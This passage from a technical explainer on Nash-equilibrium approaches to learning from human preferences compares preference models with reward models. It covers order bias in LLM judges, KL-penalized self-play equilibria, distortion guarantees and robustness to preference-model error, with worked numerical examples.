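where θ stands for the network's parameters. Reward modeling uses the same loss but requires P_θ to have the form σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If people prefer y to y′ with probability p and the model predicts q, the average loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = p, so the loss pushes the model toward the true share of people who prefer y, not just toward the majority's choice.

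The usual check is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the response humans preferred a probability of at least 50%. On comparisons with confident labels, the preference model peaked at about 78% and a reward model of the same size at about 76%. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, found a larger gap on reasoning questions. They trained both kinds of model from the same starting point on the same data, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer. On reasoning, the preference model scored 80.7% against the reward model's 74.2% when both started from Gemma-2B, and 94.8% against 87.8% when both started from LLaMA3-8B. In the other three categories, the scores were within two points of each other. They had tuned the training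 settings mainly for the reward model, so the comparison probably doesn't favor the preference model.

The gain on reasoning may come from the model reading two solutions side by side, which lets it look for the step where they differ. The gain is unlikely to come from representing cycles, since one answer in each pair is known to be better.

A developer should check the preference model's calibration as well as its accuracy, because the game's payoffs are the predicted probabilities themselves. A model that gives every correct winner a 51% chance is as accurate as one that gives it 99%, but the two define very different games. If the model is calibrated, then among held-out pairs where it gives the first response about a 70% chance of winning, that response should win about 70% of the time. With 400 such pairs, the standard error of the observed win rate is 2.3 percentage points.

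### Giving each response its own vector

Reading pairs is expensive. Comparing eight responses with each other in both orders takes 56 passes through the network, whereas a reward model needs eight. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, get the cost back down to eight by having the network turn each response into a vector and computing preferences from the vectors. Each vector consists of k pairs of coordinates (a_l, b_l), and the score for y over y′ is

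s(y ≻ y′) = Σ_l (a_l b′_l − b_l a′_l), with P(y ≻ y′) = σ(s(y ≻ y′)).

The score s is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses reverses its sign, so the two probabilities always sum to one. With one pair of coordinates, (r(y), 1), the score is r(y) − r(y′), which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

The same two coordinates can represent a cycle. If the vectors lie on a circle, s is the squared radius times the sine of the angle from y to y′. Placing A, B and C a third of a turn apart on a circle of radius 1.13 makes A beat B, B beat C and C beat A with probability 0.75 each, as in the three-answer game. Zhang and colleagues' model was almost perfectly accurate on a dataset they built to contain cycles, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

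They also prove that vectors with 2n coordinates can represent any pattern of preferences among n responses. This result is less useful for language models, where n is enormous and the number of coordinates is fixed. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with too few coordinates can fail to represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. With two coordinates, y beats y′ when y′ lies less than half a turn ahead of y. An answer that beats A, B and C therefore needs all three within the half turn ahead of it. But answers within half a turn of each other form a ranking, so they can't form a cycle. Four coordinates are enough for this case, but the paper proves that for any fixed number, some cyclic structure can't be represented together with a dominant answer. This failure matters because the minimax winner should always give the dominant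 answer.

Their remedy adds an ordinary reward score to the vector model:

s(y ≻ y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + (cyclic score from the vectors).

If the vectors can have any length, this is the earlier model with an extra pair of coordinates, (r(y), 1), so it adds a guarantee that some capacity goes to the overall ranking. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the gain was 1.23 points with Gemma-2B.

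*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a general form of these models, P(y ≻ y′) = g(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)), where φ(y) is a list of features of the response, Θ is a matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ, and g is an increasing function with g(z) + g(−z) = 1. For example, g(z) can be the logistic function σ(z) or 1/2 + z. The rank of Θ limits how complicated the cycles can be.

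### Why the two orders must agree

In any comparison, either one response wins or the two tie and each gets half a win, so P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) must sum to one. This property is called antisymmetry. The proof that the minimax winner never loses on average depends on it, and so does training with a single policy.

Models that take both responses as input together don't satisfy it automatically. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so they process the first response without any information from the second. Developers often shuffle the order of responses in the training data, but Zhang and colleagues note that the output remains highly asymmetric.

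The size of the problem varies widely between models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts were inconsistent. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined the direction of the bias in judgments of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, choosing the second in both orders 68 times and the first 38 times.

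Models trained specifically to compare responses can have the same fault. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reversing the order of every pair changed one 7-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test by 46.2 points. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that order bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality, as they usually are late in training.

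Suppose that coming first multiplies a response's odds of winning by nine, and that training always puts the policy's own response first. The policy then appears to beat a copy of itself 90% of the time. A response that should win 75% of the time wins 96%, and one that should win 25% wins 75%. Both true win rates are 25 points from a tie, but measured against the 90% that a tie now scores, the win adds 6 points and the loss subtracts 15. This distortion breaks the conditions for Smith consistency.

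Averaging over both orders restores antisymmetry:

P̄(y ≻ y′) = ½ [P(y ≻ y′) + 1 − P(y′ ≻ y)].

Adding P̄(y′ ≻ y) to P̄(y ≻ y′) cancels every term except the constants, which sum to exactly 1. The average takes two passes per pair. Picking the order at random each time takes one pass and gives the same result on average, but with more noise.

Antisymmetry doesn't make the probabilities correct. In the example, the response that should win 75% of the time wins 96% when it comes first and 25% when it comes second, which averages to only 61%. A judge that always picks the second response averages to 50% on every pair, which provides no information. If the bias multiplies the odds by the same factor for every pair, averaging the log-odds removes it completely. In the example, the odds are 27 to 1 in one order and 1 to 3 in the other, and their geometric mean is 3 to 1, or 75%. Real biases may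 not be this regular, so repeating the calibration check after averaging is worthwhile.

### Dependence on the training data

Bradley-Terry scores depend on how often each response appears in the data. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model essentially avoids this problem. Sampling a pair more often gives it more weight, but the loss on that pair is still smallest at q = p. If a reward model can't match every pair, reducing its error on some pairs increases its error on others, and the best compromise depends on the weights. A sufficiently flexible preference model can match every pair at once, whatever the weights. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers can keep the same preference model through several rounds of training, adding new comparisons as the policy changes, whereas they would have to refit a reward model from scratch.

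The argument assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any set of preferences. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that without these the model may still depend on the sampling. They expect lower sensitivity but do not present it as a measured result. With 25 judgments on a closely matched pair, the standard error of the estimated probability is 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500 judgments. Most pairs in a real dataset appear only once, so the network has to infer their probabilities from similar pairs, and its estimates will be best where the data are dense. A vector model with few coordinates also has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, as a reward model does.

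The data don't directly constrain the preference model on pairs that never appear, and training can take the policy far from the data. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier RLHF experiment in which the trained policy's responses were, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the initial one. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models of different sizes. A preference model trained on one policy's responses may be unreliable on those of another policy this different.

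### The penalized payoff

Developers therefore penalize both players for leaving the reference policy. In the penalized game, the first player receives

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts, and the second player receives one minus this amount. The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because whatever the opponent loses, the first player gains.

Munos and colleagues suggest that the reference be either the policy that generated the preference data, because the preference model is most accurate near it, or a policy already known to be safe. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, point out that many self-play methods have no such penalty, so the policy can drift further from the reference with each round. Their example is PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, which may be wrong about responses unlike those in its training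 data.

The opponent's penalty doesn't depend on π, so it has no direct effect on the first player's best reply. The first player simply maximizes P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the objective from reward training with r(y) = P(y ≻ π′). For each prompt, the best reply is therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one".

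Penalizing the opponent changes the replies that the policy trains against. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a sensible answer A but gives gibberish J once in a million replies, and the preference model wrongly predicts that J beats A 90% of the time. Against a policy that always gives A, an unpenalized opponent would give J every time, and training would teach the policy to beat gibberish. With τ = 0.1, a penalized opponent multiplies the reference odds of J by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, and gives J about once in 18,000 replies.

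Penalizing both players also keeps the game symmetric. Swapping the policies turns P_τ into 1 − P_τ, so the value of the game is still one half and both players can use the same policy. If the penalty applied to only one player, the two would generally need different policies, and training would have to maintain both.

### The fixed-point equation

At a symmetric equilibrium, each player's policy is the best reply to an identical policy. Setting π′ = π in the best-reply formula gives the equation for the regularized equilibrium π_τ:

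π_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ).

The equilibrium policy π_τ reweights the reference policy in favor of responses that more often beat π_τ itself. Because π_τ appears on both sides, the equation describes the solution but doesn't give a direct way to compute it.

Zhou and colleagues derive the equation by considering the two players separately. The second player wants P(π ≻ π′) to be low, so its best reply weights each response y by exp(−P(π ≻ y)/τ). By antisymmetry, −P(π ≻ y) equals P(y ≻ π) − 1, and the −1 cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, so the second player's formula is identical to the first's. Without antisymmetry, there would be two linked equations and two policies to find.

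The equation uses only a response's average win rate, so it treats a response that wins half the time against every response the same as one that always beats half of the policy's responses and always loses to the rest. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure, which can give more weight to bad outcomes. They prove that the new game still has a unique symmetric equilibrium and that the equation keeps its form, with the risk-adjusted win rate in place of the average.

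### One equilibrium instead of many

P(π ≻ π′) is linear in each policy, and the KL terms make the payoff concave in π and convex in π′. An equilibrium therefore exists by Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem, which extends von Neumann's result to payoffs of this kind. In any constant-sum game, one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. If (π, ν) is an equilibrium of a symmetric game, then (ν, π) is too, and therefore so are (π, π) and (ν, ν), so every equilibrium policy satisfies the fixed-point equation.

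To show that there is only one, suppose that π and ν both satisfy it. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log π(y) − log ν(y) = [P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ ν)]/τ + constant.

Multiply both sides by π(y) − ν(y) and add up over all responses. The constant drops out because both policies sum to one. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ ν) + KL(ν ‖ π), and the right side becomes 1/τ times

P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ν) − P(ν ≻ π) + P(ν ≻ ν) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0.

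Both divergences are therefore zero, and the policies are the same. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with the same cancellation in a more general framework. The cancellation fails for a preference model with order bias, because the two middle terms no longer have to sum to one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends existence and uniqueness to conversations with several turns. It also notes that the equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy, so a response that the reference never gives can't appear, however good it is.

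None of this carries over to the unpenalized game. If there are only two answers and they tie, any mixture of them is a minimax winner. Both answers win half the time against any policy, so with a penalty the fixed-point equation gives π_τ = π_ref for every positive τ. The penalty therefore selects one of the many solutions, and which one depends on the reference policy.

Ye and colleagues blur the distinction between the penalized and unpenalized games by calling the penalized game's unique equilibrium the "Minimax Winner" and "von Neumann Winner". When the unpenalized game has several minimax winners, the distance from a policy to "the" minimax winner is not well defined. Exploitability avoids this problem because it is zero for all of them.

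The regularized equilibrium also offers a weaker guarantee than the minimax winner. Since P_τ(π_τ ≻ π′) is at least one half for every π′,

P(π_τ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ [KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)].

The policy π_τ wins at least half the time against any rival that is no further from the reference policy than it is, but a rival that is further away may beat it. Tiapkin and colleagues measure progress toward π_τ with the shortfall 1/2 − min_π′ P_τ(π ≻ π′), which is exploitability with P_τ in place of P.

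### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists studied equilibria of this form long before anyone applied them to language models. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes. In its standard form, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where the expected payoff takes the other player's mistakes into account. Mistakes that lose more expected payoff are therefore rarer. Players choose at random when λ = 0 and nearly always choose the best action when λ is large.

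With a uniform reference policy, the fixed-point equation is this model with λ = 1/τ. With any other reference policy, a player who ignores the payoffs copies the reference instead of choosing uniformly. Zhou et al. and Horwitz et al. both use the economists' name for π_τ.

McKelvey and Palfrey were describing human error, though, while a developer chooses τ to keep the policy close to the reference. The equation also shows that π_τ is not usually a best reply in the unpenalized game, because it still gives responses that lose to it more than half the time. It gives them less often than better responses that are equally common under the reference.

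### Comparison with reward training

Reward training gives π_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). The game's fixed-point equation is the same except that a win rate replaces the score r(y). The win rate depends on the policy itself and always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and A beats B with probability p. A's win rate against any mixture of the two is p − 1/2 higher than B's, so the game's solution multiplies the reference odds of A over B by exp((p − 1/2)/τ). Under Bradley-Terry, the score difference is log(p/(1 − p)), so reward training multiplies the same odds by (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ). For p = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, the factor is 2.2 for the game and 81 for reward training.

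The same value of τ therefore restrains the policy much more in the game than in reward training. When A is the favorite, log(p/(1 − p)) is at least four times p − 1/2, so τ must be no more than a quarter as large in the game to change the odds by the same factor. In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues chose τ = 0.05 for reward training and 0.008 for the game. The game's value is smaller, as expected, although they searched different ranges for the two methods.

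However many answers there are, two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the odds between two answers at equilibrium can differ from their odds under the reference policy by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). If the reference policy makes one answer ten billion times less likely than another, the two can't be equally likely at equilibrium unless τ is 0.043 or less. Reward training has no such limit, because a score can be arbitrarily large.

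Changing τ doesn't generally make the two solutions agree, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. For example, if three answers have scores log 81, log 9 and 0, the first beats the second 90% of the time, the second beats the third 90% of the time, and the first beats the third 98.8% of the time. The results below use these answers and a uniform reference policy.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
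|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training, τ = 2 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Penalized game, τ = 0.3 | 69% | 20% | 11% |

Because the two score gaps are equal, reward training makes the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's equal to the ratio of the second's to the third's, whatever the value of τ. In the game, these ratios are never equal. Its policy mostly gives the first answer, and the other two nearly always lose to it, so their win rates are close together.

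The difference comes entirely from the choice of payoff, since under Bradley-Terry the penalized game with the log-odds payoff has the same solution as reward training. Ye and colleagues say they used the win probability "mostly for historical reasons", but there is also a practical reason to use it. Telling a 99% win probability from a 99.9% one takes hundreds of comparisons, and confusing the two changes the win-probability payoff by less than one percentage point. The same error changes the log-odds payoff by slightly more than a step from 50% to 90% would.

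## How the penalty moves the equilibrium

The KL penalty moves the equilibrium away from the minimax winner and toward the reference policy. How far it moves depends on the penalty strength τ, how strongly people prefer the better responses, and how rarely the reference policy produces them.

### Two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A beats B with probability 0.7, and the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time. The minimax winner always gives A. In the penalized equilibrium, the odds of A over B are the reference odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by exp(0.2/τ).

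| τ | How often the equilibrium gives A | How often "always A" beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 53% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 50% |

A becomes the more common answer only when exp(0.2/τ) exceeds 9, which means τ must be below 0.2/log 9, or about 0.091. A's rarity under the reference affects this threshold only through a logarithm. If the reference gave A once in a million replies, A would be 100,000 times rarer, but the threshold would still be 0.014, about a sixth as large.

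### Three answers in a cycle

The penalty's effect can be less obvious when preferences are cyclic, as in the three-answer game, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.75. The minimax winner of this game is uniform. The table below gives the equilibria, solved numerically from the fixed-point equation, for a reference policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In every row, the strongest opponent is the policy that always gives C.

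| τ | A | B | C | Strongest opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 11% | 59.0% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 18% | 19% | 61.3% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 18% | 28% | 58.9% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 23% | 34% | 55.0% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 31% | 34% | 51.0% |

As τ falls, the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy first rises and then drops. B's share shrinks early because B loses to A, the most common answer. Only B beats C, so C then wins more often against the policy. C's own share grows too slowly to offset this until τ is well below 0.2.

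At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium beats the reference policy 52.5% of the time but is more exploitable than the reference. A win rate above 50% against the reference therefore does not prove that training has made a policy less exploitable.

### A formula for the shortfall

The fixed-point equation gives the size of the bias exactly. Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

P(y ≻ π_τ) = τ log [π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)] + constant.

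Averaging both sides over responses from π_τ itself gives 1/2 = τ KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) + constant. Averaging over responses from a rival π′ gives P(π′ ≻ π_τ) = τ [KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π′ ‖ π_τ)] + constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant and leaves the equilibrium's shortfall from one half against that rival:

1/2 − P(π_τ ≻ π′) = τ [KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π′ ‖ π_τ) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref)].

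The middle divergence is never negative, so dropping it gives back the earlier, simpler bound of τ [KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref)].

For the rival that always gives C, at τ = 0.1, the three divergences are 2.30, 1.27 and 0.14. The exact shortfall is 0.089, as in the table, and the bound is 0.216.

The strongest rival to π_τ is the response with the highest win rate against it. By the first equation, this is always the response whose probability has risen by the largest factor over the reference. In the example it is C, which rises from 10% to 28%.

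Putting the reference itself in as the rival gives

P(π_τ ≻ π_ref) = 1/2 + τ [KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_τ)].

The equilibrium policy therefore has an average win rate of at least 1/2 against the reference. Since a win rate can't exceed 1, KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) is at most 1/(2τ).

### When the bound is empty

The bound is weakest for a rival that always gives the response least likely under the reference policy. If that response has reference probability p, then KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) is log(1/p), so the shortfall is at most τ log(1/p). *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) proves a theorem about several agents that train against one another's policies, which reduces to this bound when there is only one agent.

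This bound is useful with three answers but usually not with a language model, because the logarithms add up over tokens. A reply of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a reference probability of e^(−200), or about 10^(−87), so its log(1/p) is 200 nats (natural-log units). At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose for summarization, the bound is 1.6. This is uninformative, because no policy can fall short of one half by more than 0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would require τ = 0.00025.

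The actual shortfall can be large too. Suppose people prefer this reply to every other reply 90% of the time, and all the other replies tie. At τ = 0.008, the penalized game raises the reply's log-odds by 0.4/0.008 = 50 nats, which still leaves it 150 nats behind. The equilibrium policy therefore almost never gives the reply, and a policy that always gives it beats the equilibrium policy 90% of the time.

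This case is extreme because it treats one exact wording as the only good reply. Usually many wordings are about equally good, so their combined probability is what matters. If a rival picks only from a set of responses, in the same proportions as the reference, its divergence from the reference is log(1/q), where q is the set's total reference probability. When 1% of the reference's replies are good, log(1/q) is 4.6, and at τ = 0.008 the shortfall is at most 3.7 percentage points.

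A similar limit applies to rivals that sample n replies from the reference and pick one by any rule. Such a rival gives any particular response at most n times as often as the reference does, because the response must be among the n samples. Its divergence is therefore at most log n. For n = 64 and τ = 0.008, the shortfall is at most 3.3 points. The penalty therefore causes only a small shortfall against rivals that choose well among replies the reference already produces, but it can cause a large one against a rival with good replies that the reference almost never produces.

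### Which minimax winner the equilibrium approaches

Let the rival be any minimax winner π⋆. The equilibrium can't beat π⋆ more than half the time, so the shortfall is zero or positive, and the exact formula becomes

KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) + KL(π⋆ ‖ π_τ) ≤ KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref).

It follows that π_τ is at least as close to the reference as every minimax winner is. The same inequality shows that every minimax winner is at least as close to π_τ as it is to the reference. In the three-answer game at τ = 0.1, the uniform policy is 0.24 from the reference and π_τ is 0.14 from it.

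The inequality also determines the limit of π_τ as τ falls to zero. Assume there are finitely many responses and the reference gives each one some probability. Then τ log(1/p) goes to zero, so any limit point of π_τ is a minimax winner at least as close to the reference as every other minimax winner. Only one winner can be the closest. If two tied for closest, an equal mixture of them would also be a minimax winner and would be closer, because KL divergence is strictly convex. Therefore, π_τ converges to the minimax winner with the smallest KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref).

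For example, suppose A and B tie, both beat C by the same margin, and the reference gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Every mixture of A and B is a minimax winner. Because A and B have the same win rate against any policy, they keep their 6-to-1 ratio at every τ, and the limit as τ goes to 0 gives A 86% of the time and B 14%. The penalty thus preserves the reference's relative probabilities among equally good responses.

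Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tests the same rule on small games with many equilibria. The proof above doesn't directly apply to one of them, Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, because its players act in turn. Across 75 references that were not equilibria, Leal regressed the equilibrium that training reached on the one the rule predicted. The slope was 0.97, where a perfect match would give 1. Part of the gap came from Kuhn poker, where Leal attributes it to a penalty still well above zero.

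### Whether the 50% guarantee is lost

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, object that the penalized game's equilibrium no longer wins at least half the time against every policy. Wang and colleagues argue that this equilibrium fails to reflect people's true preferences, and that a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the solution further from the original equilibrium. Both papers propose algorithms that remove the bias by updating the reference policy during training.

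The examples above support the objection about the guarantee, but only partly support the point about distance. In the three-answer game, the divergence KL(π⋆ ‖ π_τ) shrinks steadily as the penalty weakens, from 0.24 for the reference to 0.18 at τ = 0.2 and 0.10 at τ = 0.1. However, exploitability is higher at both of those values of τ than for the reference.

The best reply to the critics is *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), which measures success by how satisfied users are on average, not by how often a policy wins. In the model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and these utilities can differ considerably between users. A user chooses y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), where β measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. (Many papers use β for the penalty strength, which is unrelated.) A training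 method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the policy may deliver only a fifth of the achievable utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons reveal little about strength of preference. Take β = 5, and suppose that 20% of people get utility 1 from an answer X and nothing from any other answer, while 80% get nothing from X and 0.1 from each of the others. X then wins about half of its comparisons with every other answer, and the other answers tie among themselves. The comparisons give no reason to choose X, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee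 a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses.

The equilibrium achieves exactly this value. The proof uses the fact that the equilibrium wins at least half the time against the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The function σ is steepest at zero, so a small difference in utility changes the probability of a user's choice by at most β/4 per unit, while a difference of 1 changes it by σ(β) − 1/2. Together, these facts give an upper bound on the win rate in terms of a weighted difference of the two policies' average utilities. Since the win rate is at least one half, the ratio of the best permitted policy's average utility to the equilibrium's is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2), which is the value above.

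Reward training does worse. Without a KL limit, it gives the response with the highest average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this with the Borda rule from voting theory. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of reward training is at most the square of the equilibrium's distortion, and that for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the equilibrium's distortion.

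| β | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Equilibrium | Reward training, upper bound without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with a KL limit, the distortion of reward training can grow exponentially in β. The following numbers fit their construction. Let β = 10, and suppose that 99.98% of people get utility 0.1 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C, while the remaining 0.02% get utility 1 from B and 0 from A and C. C almost always beats both A and B, but B beats C 0.025% of the time, while A beats C only 0.022% of the time. B therefore gets a higher score than A if nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C.

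Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and C so rarely that no permitted policy can give C often, while the KL limit allows any split between A and B. Reward training gives B almost every time, for an average utility of 0.0002. Always giving A would yield 0.1, so the distortion is 500. The equilibrium favors A because people choose A over B in 73% of direct comparisons.

The example works only if the training data are very unlike the reference policy. It is an open question how bad the distortion can get when the comparisons come from the reference itself. Gölz and colleagues also consider data in which the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. The distortion of reward training is then unbounded for a given β, while the equilibrium's bound is unchanged.

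They state these results for players who must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference, and they show that the penalized game is equivalent. For any τ, the equilibrium π_τ has at least the stated fraction of the utility of every policy whose divergence from the reference is no larger than its own. The set of policies in this comparison therefore depends on τ. When the penalty is very strong, π_τ stays very close to the reference, and the guarantee compares it only with policies that are at least as close.

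The criticism and the reply can both be right. In the two-answer example at τ = 0.1, the equilibrium is 0.41 from the reference, and no policy within that distance beats it. The policy that always gives A is 2.30 from the reference and beats the equilibrium 61% of the time. The criticism matters to a developer who would deploy a policy that far from the reference. But if the preference model is too unreliable at that distance, the 61% win rate is also in doubt.

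### Guarantees for groups of users

The distortion bound is an average over all users, so a group of users can still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to policies that can depend on a user's groups, for example through account settings. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can solve a separate game for each. If they do overlap, a user can belong to several games but receives only one response, and solving a separate game for every combination of K groups could require 2^K games.

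The algorithm learns a single policy from one comparison per user. It ensures that, within every group, no fixed permitted policy beats the learned one by much on average. This gives each group the same distortion bound as the whole population has in the ordinary game. If almost all members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

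In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Four options is a very small problem, though, and the number of comparisons the theory requires grows at least in proportion to the number of possible responses. The guarantee is therefore better suited to choosing from a short list than to generating free text.

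### Errors in the preference model

Ye and colleagues interpret the penalty strength τ as a measure of how much to trust the preference model. With two answers and a reference that gives each half the time, the equilibrium's log-odds are (p − 1/2)/τ, so an error of e in the predicted probability p shifts them by e/τ. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time but the model predicts 49%. Without a penalty, the solution switches from always A to always B. A's share falls only from 52.5% to 47.5% with τ = 0.1, but from 78% to 22% with τ = 0.008. A penalty weak enough to keep the bias small therefore gives much less protection against such errors.

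Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call such a result a fragile consensus, where the policy concentrates on responses whose lead is within the noise. To address this, they let the opponent choose the preference probabilities as well as a policy, as long as the probabilities stay within a set KL divergence of the model's estimates. All the pairs for a prompt share this limit, and turning one 55% preference into a tie adds 0.005 to the divergence.

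The extra freedom makes the game much harder to solve. Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation, and their convergence guarantee is for the average policy, not the last one. Their method optimizes for the worst case, and its worst case was better than Nash-MD's on every prompt in their small tabular games. The summarization results are more informative. Outside model judges preferred the method's summaries to Nash-MD's in five of six configurations.

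Ye and colleagues analyze a similar kind of caution for training on a fixed dataset. Their algorithm keeps every candidate preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and trains the policy against the least favorable of them. With n comparisons and N candidate functions, the shortfall in the penalized game is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4 √(2 log(N/δ) × C/n).

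The coverage coefficient C measures how large a candidate's error is on matches between the equilibrium policy and possible rivals, relative to its error on the training pairs. With a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and a million comparisons, the bound is 0.018 if C = 1 but 0.56 if C = 1,000, which is too large to be useful. C must account for every possible rival, however far from the data, and Ye and colleagues conclude from the large distances between real language models that C is probably enormous. They therefore recommend collecting new comparisons during training.

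### Learning from limited comparisons

A penalty can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Lee and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of an estimated preference model has a shortfall in the true penalized game that is at most proportional to the squared estimation error divided by τ. Without a penalty, their bound shrinks only in proportion to the error. The result holds for KL divergence and any other strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

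In the two-answer game, an error of e in the preference probability shifts the policy's log-odds by e/τ. The payoff is almost flat near the penalized equilibrium, so this shift lowers it by at most e²/(8τ), which is about 0.0001 for e = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. Without a penalty, the same error can make the policy always give the wrong answer, lowering the payoff by up to 0.01.

This comparison favors the penalty because it measures the penalized policy only against the penalized equilibrium and leaves out the bias. If the reference gives the better answer 10% of the time, the two bounds add up to e²/(8τ) + 2.3τ. Even at the best choice of τ, this sum is about 1.07e, which is no better than the bound without a penalty. Faster learning therefore helps a developer who wants the penalized equilibrium, but not necessarily one who wants the minimax winner.

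Lee and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the total shortfall over all T rounds of collecting comparisons. They assume that each response has known features and that the data cover those features well. Under these assumptions, their bound grows roughly as (log T)²/τ, compared with √T for a method that doesn't use the penalty's curvature. Their bound also grows with the fourth power of the number of features, so it is lower than the √T bound only after many rounds.

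A weak penalty can make learning far slower when the algorithm must find good responses itself. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* analyzes INPO, a method that trains on comparisons between the current policy's own responses. The paper constructs a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO makes no real progress until the number of comparisons exceeds δe^(1/(4τ))/4. For δ = 0.5, this threshold is about 34,000 comparisons at τ = 0.02 and 9 billion at τ = 0.01.

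The current policy almost never produces the responses that would expose its weaknesses, so those responses are rarely compared. The paper's solution is to train a separate explorer policy to find opponents that the data cover poorly, and to include its responses in the comparisons. This removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ. A variant that needs more computation has regret that grows only as log T. The constructed game is a worst case, but it resembles the earlier example of an excellent reply that the reference policy almost never gives.

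### Choosing the penalty strength

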